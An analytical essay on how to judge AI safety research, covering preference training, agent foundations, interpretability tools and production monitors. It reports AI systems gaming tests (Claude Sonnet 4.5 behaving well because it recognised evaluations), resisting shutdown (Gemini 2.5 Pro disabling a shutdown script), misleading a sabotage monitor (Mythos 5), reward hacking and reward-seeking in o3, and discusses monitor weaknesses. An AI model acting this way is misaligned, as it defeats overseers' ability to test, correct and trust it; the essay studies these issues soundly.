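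The team tried eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a built-in score, hidden from the agent, that the researchers used to check its progress. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved at most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. At Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human judges came from a single training run, and for two of the robot tasks one of the researchers did the judging.

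They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. No score for a backflip existed, so they offered a video as evidence.

One failure had already appeared in a variant where all the comparisons came early in training. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. They hoped the approach would one day let powerful systems serve complex human values, but their experiments were very far from testing that, because anyone can see whether a robot has landed upright and none of the agents could lie.

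A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the comparisons with human demonstrations. The resulting agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two. The paper also reported reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward by doing something nobody wanted, so this weakness was on record four years before ChatGPT.

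### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), building on smaller studies. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. In 61% of cases, people preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the posters had written. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

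Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, the preference for their feedback-trained models fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter version. Labellers had also spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the team couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for the imitating model to learn from. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of learning from preferences from that of carefully collected data.

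The researchers also tested what happens when training optimizes a model too strongly for a high predicted score. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be the ones people liked less.

Stiennon and colleagues described the errors of a bad summariser as "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", since a reader can go back to the original. They expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous errors, and they left tasks that people can't easily judge to future work. They also recommended a thorough study of potential harms before anyone put the models into products for the public.

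In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a set of models called InstructGPT, mostly on requests that OpenAI's customers had typed. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' outputs. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained only to predict text. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

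The researchers worried that requests written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test with requests that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT by about the same margin.

The evidence on safety was weaker. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It was not significantly better on two tests of social bias, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness.

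Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure honesty directly, because this would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs". They instead measured whether the statements were true. They also stopped asking contractors to rate whether outputs were potentially harmful, because the ratings required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

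In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. By then preference training had beaten good alternatives on real requests, which is a strong reason to use it in a chatbot. But none of these experiments had tested whether a more capable model would learn to deceive the people rating it.

### Replacing the human judge

AI judges are one possible answer to the shortage of capable judges. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to 16 written principles, then trained a model on the rewritten answers. A second model compared pairs of new answers and chose the less harmful one, again according to the principles. This produced 182,831 harmlessness judgements without human labels, though people still supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. The rest of the process was ordinary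 preference training.

Crowdworkers who talked to the resulting models found them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than older models trained on human judgements of harm. But the comparison was not quite even, because the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. For this test, Bai and colleagues told them that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. The older models were trained on judgements collected under instructions that probably rewarded dodging. Bai and colleagues disclosed this difference and suspected that it had lowered the older models' scores.

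Overtrained versions scolded people, or answered hostile questions with "you are valid, valued, and cared for." The AI critic's objections to the first drafts were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful.

Bai and colleagues hoped that AI judges could eventually supervise systems beyond human ability, provided that the judge's abilities kept pace with those of the model it supervised and the judge itself stayed aligned. These conditions play the same role as the assumptions behind a conditional guarantee. The crowdworkers' comparisons could not test either condition, because they covered only conversations that crowdworkers could judge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a co-author, later complained that a world model and a verifier only move the original problem, which is also true of an AI judge.

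### Demands for results from theory

Christiano later turned to theoretical work on heuristic arguments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* dismisses this work as "galaxy-brained math proofs", arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition. That argument is about what has usually worked and would count equally against any theoretical project, so it is not an isolated demand for rigour. Its weakness is that progress in deep learning has mostly meant higher scores on things people can measure, while theorists tend to worry about behaviour that tests would miss.

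Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, has attracted more of these dismissals than any other agenda. In December 2024 an alignment theorist posted a scathing review of the whole field on an online forum, arguing that the demand for results had ruined it. The review imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob picks an easier problem, produces some small results and keeps his funding, whether or not the results matter. Over time, the reviewer argued, the field fills with people like Bob, who choose problems because they are easy to make progress on. On this view, an agenda's early successes are poor evidence that it deserves support.

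One commenter held nearly the opposite view and called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". Its theorists sometimes assume unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world, and no real system has either. The commenter thought the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Another replied that machine-learning researchers idealise too. For example, a standard theorem about which functions neural networks can approximate puts no limit on the size of the network. And it was researchers in agent foundations who had tried to do without the sharp boundary.

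That is a good defence of idealisation, but the castle's critics also complained that nobody had connected the idealised results to a real model. This complaint doesn't apply to the approximation theorem, because people have trained and measured an enormous number of real networks.

In 2022, a researcher claimed that the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover would be empirical. She compared the theorists who first described the problem to founders who end up with about a tenth of their company's shares. An opponent answered that five years of empirical research had made models more capable and done approximately nothing for alignment, and tentatively judged that the work on summaries had been bad for the world. A defender of that work replied that first steps look boring but later ones depend on them. Theorists could use almost the same argument to ask for patience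 with their own work.

People disagree about what a result in agent foundations would look like. The forum post *Agent foundations* describes a field that fits neither the model of science nor that of mathematics. A scientific theory has to match observations and gains support when it predicts new ones, while a mathematical theorem has to follow from axioms and needn't describe anything real. In the discussion, a critic compared the field to string theory because both study things that nobody can yet experiment on. A researcher in the field answered that he wanted a theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked for examples of such predictions.

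*Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking* explains why the lack of predictions matters. Theorists who can hardly imagine a relevant experiment cannot discover that their theory is wrong for the question. They can prove theorems correctly for years without noticing, because a proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions.

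The forum writer IanWS compared agent foundations to continental philosophy, a European tradition that many English-speaking philosophers find obscure. IanWS complained that some theorists leave their assumptions implicit and work backwards from abstractions, and proposed tying each theory to explicit axioms. IanWS added that the post was not a critique of agent foundations as such. Readers objected that the post faulted the field both for too little rigour and for too much formalism, and gave few examples.

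One of those readers, who had lectured on the subject, made the more useful request that researchers use the theories to study existing chatbots, for example to find out whether ChatGPT follows a particular theory of decision-making or how another chatbot updates its beliefs. This should be possible if the theories apply to any agent. A defender of the field pointed out that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but researchers should still be able to use a theory of all agents to learn something about the ones people already have. If the theory covers only ideal agents, its advocates need a separate argument that future AI will resemble those agents.

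### Whether the demand is unfair

The charge of unfairness against the engineer is correct. When preference training was as new as the agenda he refuses to fund, its best results were a backflip and some Atari scores. He demands evidence from a full-sized language model, which Christiano and colleagues could not have provided and which took researchers five more years to produce. He also accepted his own method without evidence about deception.

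The charge of unequal scrutiny mostly fails against the critics of agent foundations. They ask for a testable prediction about an existing model, which is less than preference training could offer in 2017. Even before then, researchers had taught agents simpler tasks from human preferences, and each later step produced a measurable success on a harder task. The early experiments were also safe, since a failed Atari run only meant that the agent lost a video game. They were cheap too, at about $25 in computing and $36 in labour per run at the American minimum wage.

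Still, preference training had the advantage of being easy to test, which has little to do with its merit as a safety method. Its basic claim, that a machine can learn what a person likes, can be tested on a two-second video clip. A small-scale version of an AI that outwits its overseers is much harder to build. The theorist's complaint that researchers study what is easiest to test is therefore partly justified, because the early successes all came from the part of the problem that people could judge.

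Hindsight can also mislead. People study the early papers on preference training because the method succeeded. Other agendas may have had equally promising small results and then led nowhere, so one success can't establish how well a small result like the backflip predicts a useful product.

The argument from low stakes justified leniency while the models were playing games and summarising Reddit posts, but it became much weaker once companies gave the same kind of training to agents that can break into other companies' computers.

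### What to ask for, and when

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, thought people should judge a research programme by how it develops over time. He used "programme" to mean a series of theories built around a core of assumptions that its supporters protect from refutation. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that others have found. Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, because they can take decades to produce successful predictions.

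One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5, which seemed to refute the hypothesis. A century later, scientists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

Lakatos thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme but had to be honest about its record, and that journals and funders were entitled to turn it down. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that advice to wait means little without a time limit, because a programme's supporters can always ask for more time.

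By this standard, preference training was clearly progressive between 2017 and 2022 in making models useful. It had shown much less on work that people can't judge. Stiennon and colleagues identified the problem in 2020, and two years later Bai and colleagues proposed a solution that depended on two untested conditions. Agent foundations is harder to classify. The lecturer who wanted to apply its theories to ChatGPT traced most of them to ideas from around 2014. A dozen years is not long by Prout's standards, but it is long enough to ask the field's researchers which predictions they expect to make first.

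In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a scientific tradition and pursuing one. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue another that has solved fewer if it is now solving them faster, as Galileo's physics did when it still explained much less than Aristotle's. Accepting a tradition corresponds roughly to relying on a safety method, and pursuing one to funding a research agenda.

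Laudan also counted solving conceptual problems, such as a contradiction inside a theory, as progress, so a theorem can be a real result. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, therefore counts as progress even if it has not made any chatbot safer. But his rule doesn't help much with a first grant, because an agenda that nobody has worked on has no rate of progress. A funder has to judge it by the importance of the question and the value of finding out, which can be high even when failure is likely.

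Together, the two philosophers suggest asking for more as the commitment grows.

| Decision | What it is fair to ask of an agenda | What preference training could offer |
|---|---|---|
| First small grant | A clear problem, explicit assumptions and a reason to think the approach could work | Before 2017: simple tasks, some with simulated judges |
| Larger or renewed grant | A small result that could have gone the other way, such as a working toy system, a prediction about an existing model or a proof that settles a recognised question | 2017: simulated robots and Atari games, with failures reported |
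| Use in a product whose output people can check | A comparison with good alternatives on real tasks at full size | 2022: InstructGPT |
| Reliance for work that people cannot check | Tests of deception, and of tasks beyond the judges' ability | Neither, in the experiments from 2017 to 2022 |

Critics who want agent foundations to predict something about ChatGPT are asking for evidence from the second row. That is a reasonable request to make of a field that has already had years of support.

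The last row applies to preference training as much as to any agenda. If a company lets AI agents do research its staff can't check, it is relying on preference training for something the early experiments never covered. Years of satisfied users don't provide the missing evidence, because users can rate only what they can judge.

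## Interpretability under both standards

Preference training works only as well as its judges can tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to get past that limit by examining the computations inside a model, where signs of deception might be visible even if every answer looked fine. People have made both errors in judging this field. Supporters have compared the known faults of testing with a complete understanding of models that nobody has, while sceptics have dismissed the whole field because it had not yet produced much. Part of the agenda has also come into use, so the same people have had to answer different questions at different times.

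### The ideal of full understanding

When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Engineers can print every number without knowing what any of them means. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of the company's interpretability research, says at the start that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim for years was to understand these networks fully, by splitting them into parts that people can interpret and then describing how the parts combine to produce behaviour.

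Advocates contrast interpretability with behavioural testing, in which people give a model inputs and judge what it does. One advocate, who trains simplified networks, compares testing to finding a software bug by having the program print messages. Each run yields a small clue, and together the clues can mislead, whereas a debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything at once. The same advocate warns that a safety method nobody understands may stop working without notice.

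This is a fair description of the weakness of testing, but nobody has such a debugger for a large model. The argument supports trying to build one. It becomes a nirvana comparison if someone uses it to tell a company to rely less on its tests and more on its understanding of the model, when the company has very little of that understanding. The advocate acknowledges this and says that full understanding may not be possible.

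One obstacle appeared early. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

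Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder may have more than 100,000 features to choose from, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time. In a common version, it minimises

reconstruction error + λ × number of features in use

where a larger λ makes it use fewer. The hope was that each feature would match one concept that a person could name. Anthropic applied the technique to a tiny one-layer network in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, seven months later.

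### A contest with a simple probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They reasoned that a tool that would eventually serve ambitious aims should already do something that other methods couldn't.

The task was to recognise when a user wants something harmful, even if the request uses a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's rules. The model was Gemma 2 9B, which has about nine billion parameters. The training set contained 4,046 prompts. A harder test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked alarming, for instance because they contained a dangerous request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

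The baseline was a linear probe, about the simplest detector that works on activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs "harmful" if the total is high. The sparse probes did the same with a small number of the autoencoder's features. The team predicted that they would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector restricted to a few meaningful concepts is less able to learn accidental patterns.

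The linear probe instead generalized better than the probes built on autoencoder features. The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. Probes with around 20 features separated the familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

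The original autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on this reconstruction, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues picked a task on which they expected the autoencoders to have an advantage, and retrained them when the first results were disappointing. But the comparison still favoured the linear probe in one respect. The team noticed that an autoencoder feature for question marks separated the two groups of prompts very well, because only the harmless group contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways from the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from a flaw they had found using the autoencoders.

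Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on a wide range of datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, their autoencoder probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in every setting they examined. They could also find flaws in datasets by simpler means. In an informal follow-up, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled that they had been misled by promising results several times, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They did this even though they had wanted the autoencoders to win, whereas many inventors of new optimizers had compared their work with a badly tuned AdamW.

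Smith and colleagues did not think any one failure proved much, and they cited an Anthropic study in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. They worried because, after so much work by the field, it was still hard to find a practical task on which the technique clearly outperformed others. They moved most of their effort elsewhere and kept the autoencoders as one tool among several.

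The field had also been measuring its progress badly. Researchers had mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features, using artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the four leading designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A high average for readability can mislead too. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary autoencoder that would score very well but explain almost nothing, because nearly every feature detects one particular pair of words while a few unreadable ones do everything important.

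These results count against sparse autoencoders, not against looking inside models in general, because the linear probe that beat them also reads activations. The tasks also suited the probe, which needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but especially good at discovering unknown ones. The question-mark feature fits this, since nobody had thought to look for question marks. Anyone who defends autoencoders this way should still compare them with other ways of discovering unknowns.

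### Potts's missing success story

In August 2025 Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, replied to the field's critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Some critics believe that the best networks will always be too complex to explain. Potts (2025) answers that people built these systems and can inspect every part of them, while biologists keep studying organisms that nobody designed. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed.

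Other critics say that analysis hasn't improved AI. Potts lists cases in which he thinks it has, starting with a 2013 method for tracing what an image network responds to, which its inventors used to build a record-setting classifier. He adds that less formal study of how networks behave, which he also counts as interpretability work, has led to many basic improvements.

Potts also names fields that people once considered irrelevant, such as neural networks themselves and number theory before modern encryption. He picked them knowing that they later succeeded, so, like the backflip, they provide little evidence about interpretability's chances.

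Potts thinks the critics of interpretability are strongest on safety. In his view, safety gains so far have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. His example is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Nobody is publicly known to have used analysis of the model's internals to foresee the problem or help fix it. Potts concludes that he still has no safety success story for interpretability to point to.

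He may have been too hard on his field here, or too easy on it earlier. He credits interpretability with improvements that came from informal analysis, but not with finding the causes of the flattery, which he also attributes to informal analysis. OpenAI's investigation was a modest success for interpretability if the definition is broad enough to include informal analysis, and his list of past improvements gets shorter if it isn't.

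The essay is clearest where Potts asks what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model. He would have large, varied teams of people and AI systems attack it, and would rely on their findings in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He admits that interpretability had not yet had a safety success, but this matters mainly for deciding what to rely on now, not what to fund.

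### Practical tasks or full understanding

Interpretability had a better candidate for a success story by December 2025. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. The true rate could be different, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem, but the researchers had used the model's internals to repair a behavioural test that had stopped working.

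In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) use this case to explain why DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. The task can be about understanding. In one example, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it.

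They thought their own autoencoder research would have gone faster with such tests. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, they learned little about whether the technique could work, because nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They now try to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

They also advise trying the easiest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it plainly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

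A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write down that they are about to lie. It would do very well on a badly designed test but miss the deception that matters.

One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world, and that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will be useful tend to avoid the most important questions. Another participant answered that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Neither gave numbers to support their claim. Nanda and colleagues concede that their rules may cause the field to miss some breakthroughs, and agree that some researchers should keep following their curiosity. They mainly dispute what share of the field should do so.

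The advocate with the debugger defended the ambitious aim soon afterwards and argued that it too can be measured. If somebody explains when each feature becomes active, researchers can replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. They can similarly test a circuit, a small set of connected parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, by disrupting everything outside it. The advocate admitted that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests of this kind, so the field has to use weaker ones.

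Using the zero to dismiss only the ambitious agenda would be an isolated demand for rigour, since behavioural testing doesn't explain any mechanism and would also score zero. The zero is still a real problem for the advocate, because a test that every technique fails completely cannot distinguish an agenda that is making slow progress from one that will never succeed. Progress has to be judged on weaker measures, and one of these, reconstruction error, had looked encouraging for a long time.

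In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. The advocate's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The results aren't fully comparable, because the team trains new networks to be simple, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. The advocate acknowledges this, and hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

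The sharpest response was a comment under the post. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter wrote, it is unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. If it means answering one question at a time, the person still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. A more modest version would accept good arguments in place of proof, but when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. The commenter saw little difference between this version and the pragmatic approach, and objected to praising a "probably impossible thing" and then proposing to build it.

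The complaint resembles Demsetz's. The commenter objected to using an unreachable goal to justify the projects under the ambitious heading, but liked most of them, wanted them funded, and suspected that the two sides would mostly agree on what to do. A project to explain simplified networks can be worth funding even if nobody ever explains a large model completely.

In the more recent and more optimistic *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. He helped find the best-known example, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and now thinks it was ordinary generalisation. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A project he started at OpenAI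 in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

If Cammarata is right, the autoencoders were untangling something that was mostly not tangled, and their poor results are weak evidence about whether people can understand networks directly. But the two percentages are hard to compare because the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on where he sets the thresholds. Knowing what each neuron responds to also would not explain how billions of connections produce a decision. Researchers should test his claim as DeepMind's team tested the autoencoders, on a practical task against a strong baseline.

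### Who should pay for the overhead

A forum writer complained in 2026 that the pragmatic approach is a trap. The writer argued that interpretability researchers do the extra work of reading activations, but reviewers compare their results with those of methods that only look at a model's outputs. The writer predicted that the surviving projects would be those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned something about the model, and wanted researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving metrics.

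This complaint is wrong for a company choosing a monitor. If a cheap method detects harmful prompts as well as an expensive one, the company should buy the cheap one, because the other's expense counts against it. Ignoring interpretability's overhead would be what Demsetz called the fallacy of the free lunch. The complaint also leaves out the fact that the baseline that beat the autoencoders was a linear probe, which reads activations too.

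The distinction between understanding a model and beating a baseline matters more in a funding decision. A study can teach researchers something true about a model without beating any baseline, and a funder who looks only at baselines will miss that. But no one has to choose permanently between the two aims, because the hidden-goal experiment measures understanding and also produces a score.

The writer's main example was the natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. One of the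 lead researchers is Kantamneni, who had wanted the older autoencoders to win and reported that they didn't.

This training does not directly reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describing model may add its own inferences, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation. The forum writer concluded that the tool may fail both as an explanation and as a safety measure. The point about explanation is largely right, since the describing model is itself a large network that nobody fully understands.

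The evidence on safety is better than the writer acknowledges. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked the findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. DeepMind's team had looked for this kind of result in 2025 and not found it.

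### Monitors in production

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved more tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

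The difficulty of the old aim is only part of the explanation. Lindsey also points out that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needed its interpretability researchers to help explain the break-ins of 2026. These pressures would have pulled people away from long-term research even if it had been going well. So the change is moderate evidence that full understanding is far off, and weak evidence that it is impossible. DeepMind's earlier move adds less evidence than a fully independent decision would, because the two teams had exchanged views.

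The change also affects what outsiders can fairly ask. In 2023, when Anthropic was analyzing a one-layer network, demanding a detection rate would have been absurd. By 2025, after heavy investment, a comparison with a linear probe was reasonable, and the researchers made it themselves. A monitor in production has to be judged by the same standards as any other method in use, including how often it raises false alarms.

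A monitor's false-positive rate can determine whether it is usable. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. Staff will receive about 100 false alarms for every harmful action. A detector can look nearly perfect on a few thousand test prompts, as DeepMind's linear probe did, and still raise too many false alarms to be acted on alone.

Simple probes are moving towards use as well. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task. Other tools are at an earlier stage, such as the improved method in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Readers of the newsletter are asked to treat its contents like thoughts shared at a lab meeting,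 and it would be unfair to hold such a tool to the standard for a production monitor.

A secondary defence should be judged by how many harmful actions it catches that the existing monitor misses, not by whether it outperforms that monitor. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs and written reasoning catches 80% of harmful actions, and one that reads activations catches 50%. The second adds nothing if it catches only what the first already catches, but if the two make their mistakes independently, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of harmful actions, which is half as many as the first misses alone.

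In the Mythos 5 incident, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which misled Anthropic's sabotage monitor. The incident shows why it is hard to guess how much that monitor's mistakes would overlap with those of a second monitor that reads activations. If the activations contained doubts that the model did not write down, the second monitor might have raised the alarm. If the model believed what it wrote, the second monitor would probably have reported the same belief and made the same mistake.

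## When unequal scrutiny is justified

Shared faults matter for whole methods as well as for monitors, because a fault in preference training is a reason to switch only if the replacement lacks it. A fair judge may therefore give great weight to a recorded failure that the replacement would avoid and almost none to one it would share. The judge may also ask much more of a company releasing a model than of a researcher with a plan.

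### Faults that the next version will keep

Suppose a method in use fails ten times per million uses. Eight of those failures come from a bug that developers have a 90% chance of fixing in the next version, and the other two result from how the method works. The expected rate for the next version is 0.8 + 2, or 2.8 failures per million uses, and most of those result from how the method works. If failures of that kind double with each generation of models, there will be 16 per million uses after three generations. Someone choosing a method for future systems should care more about those two failures than about the other eight.

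*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classifies 13 known problems of RLHF as tractable, meaning that developers could address them and still be using RLHF. It classifies another 10 as fundamental, meaning that a method that overcame them would no longer be RLHF.

One tractable problem is that judges may not see everything that matters. In one experiment, people used flat images to judge a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object, because they couldn't tell the difference. Showing them more of the scene would address that. More information doesn't help when the work itself is too hard to judge, a problem that Casper and colleagues class as fundamental. They cite a study in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries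 and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

The labels "tractable" and "fundamental" are less definite than they sound, and Casper and colleagues call the distinction "soft". They classed vulnerability to attack as tractable even though nobody had managed to certify a model against realistic attacks. Some of the problems they classed as fundamental can be reduced with more effort. For example, suppose a judge always gives type A answers a 1. The same judge gives type B answers a 10 when they notice what is good about them, which happens 40% of the time, and a 0 otherwise. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B averages 4. Developers can reduce this problem by asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer, but each judgement then takes more effort.

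Even a truly fundamental limitation of RLHF may not be a reason to prefer another method, because the other method may share it. Casper and colleagues point out that many of RLHF's problems belong to machine learning or alignment in general, and that it may be hard to find methods that fail in unrelated ways. The table shows whether six of the limitations they call fundamental also apply to two research agendas as designed.

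| Limitation of RLHF | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult work well | Avoided for the proof, but people must judge the specification and world model | Mostly avoided in training the Predictor |
| Training can reward misleading people | Avoided for the proof, since a verifier ignores persuasion | Avoided if training is consequence-invariant |
| One reward cannot represent a diverse society | Shared, since somebody chooses the specification | Shared, since somebody chooses which harms to block |
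| Strong optimisation exploits an imperfect measure | Shared if the AI searches for plans that pass a flawed specification | Possible in an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will pass |
| Behaviour can fail in unfamiliar situations | Shared where the world model is wrong | Shared, and outside the theorem |
| Capable agents gain from seeking power | Shared by the AI that proposes actions, though the verifier may block them | Avoided in the Predictor if its assumptions hold; open for the agent |

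The agendas' clearest advantage is that they rely less on human judges. People who cite RLHF's limitations to argue for them should focus on that difference and leave out the difficulty of deciding whose values count, because every method faces it.

### A fault that grew with training

The 2023 survey described how a model trained with RLHF might come to pursue the reward process itself instead of the intended goal. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, have since measured something close to this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

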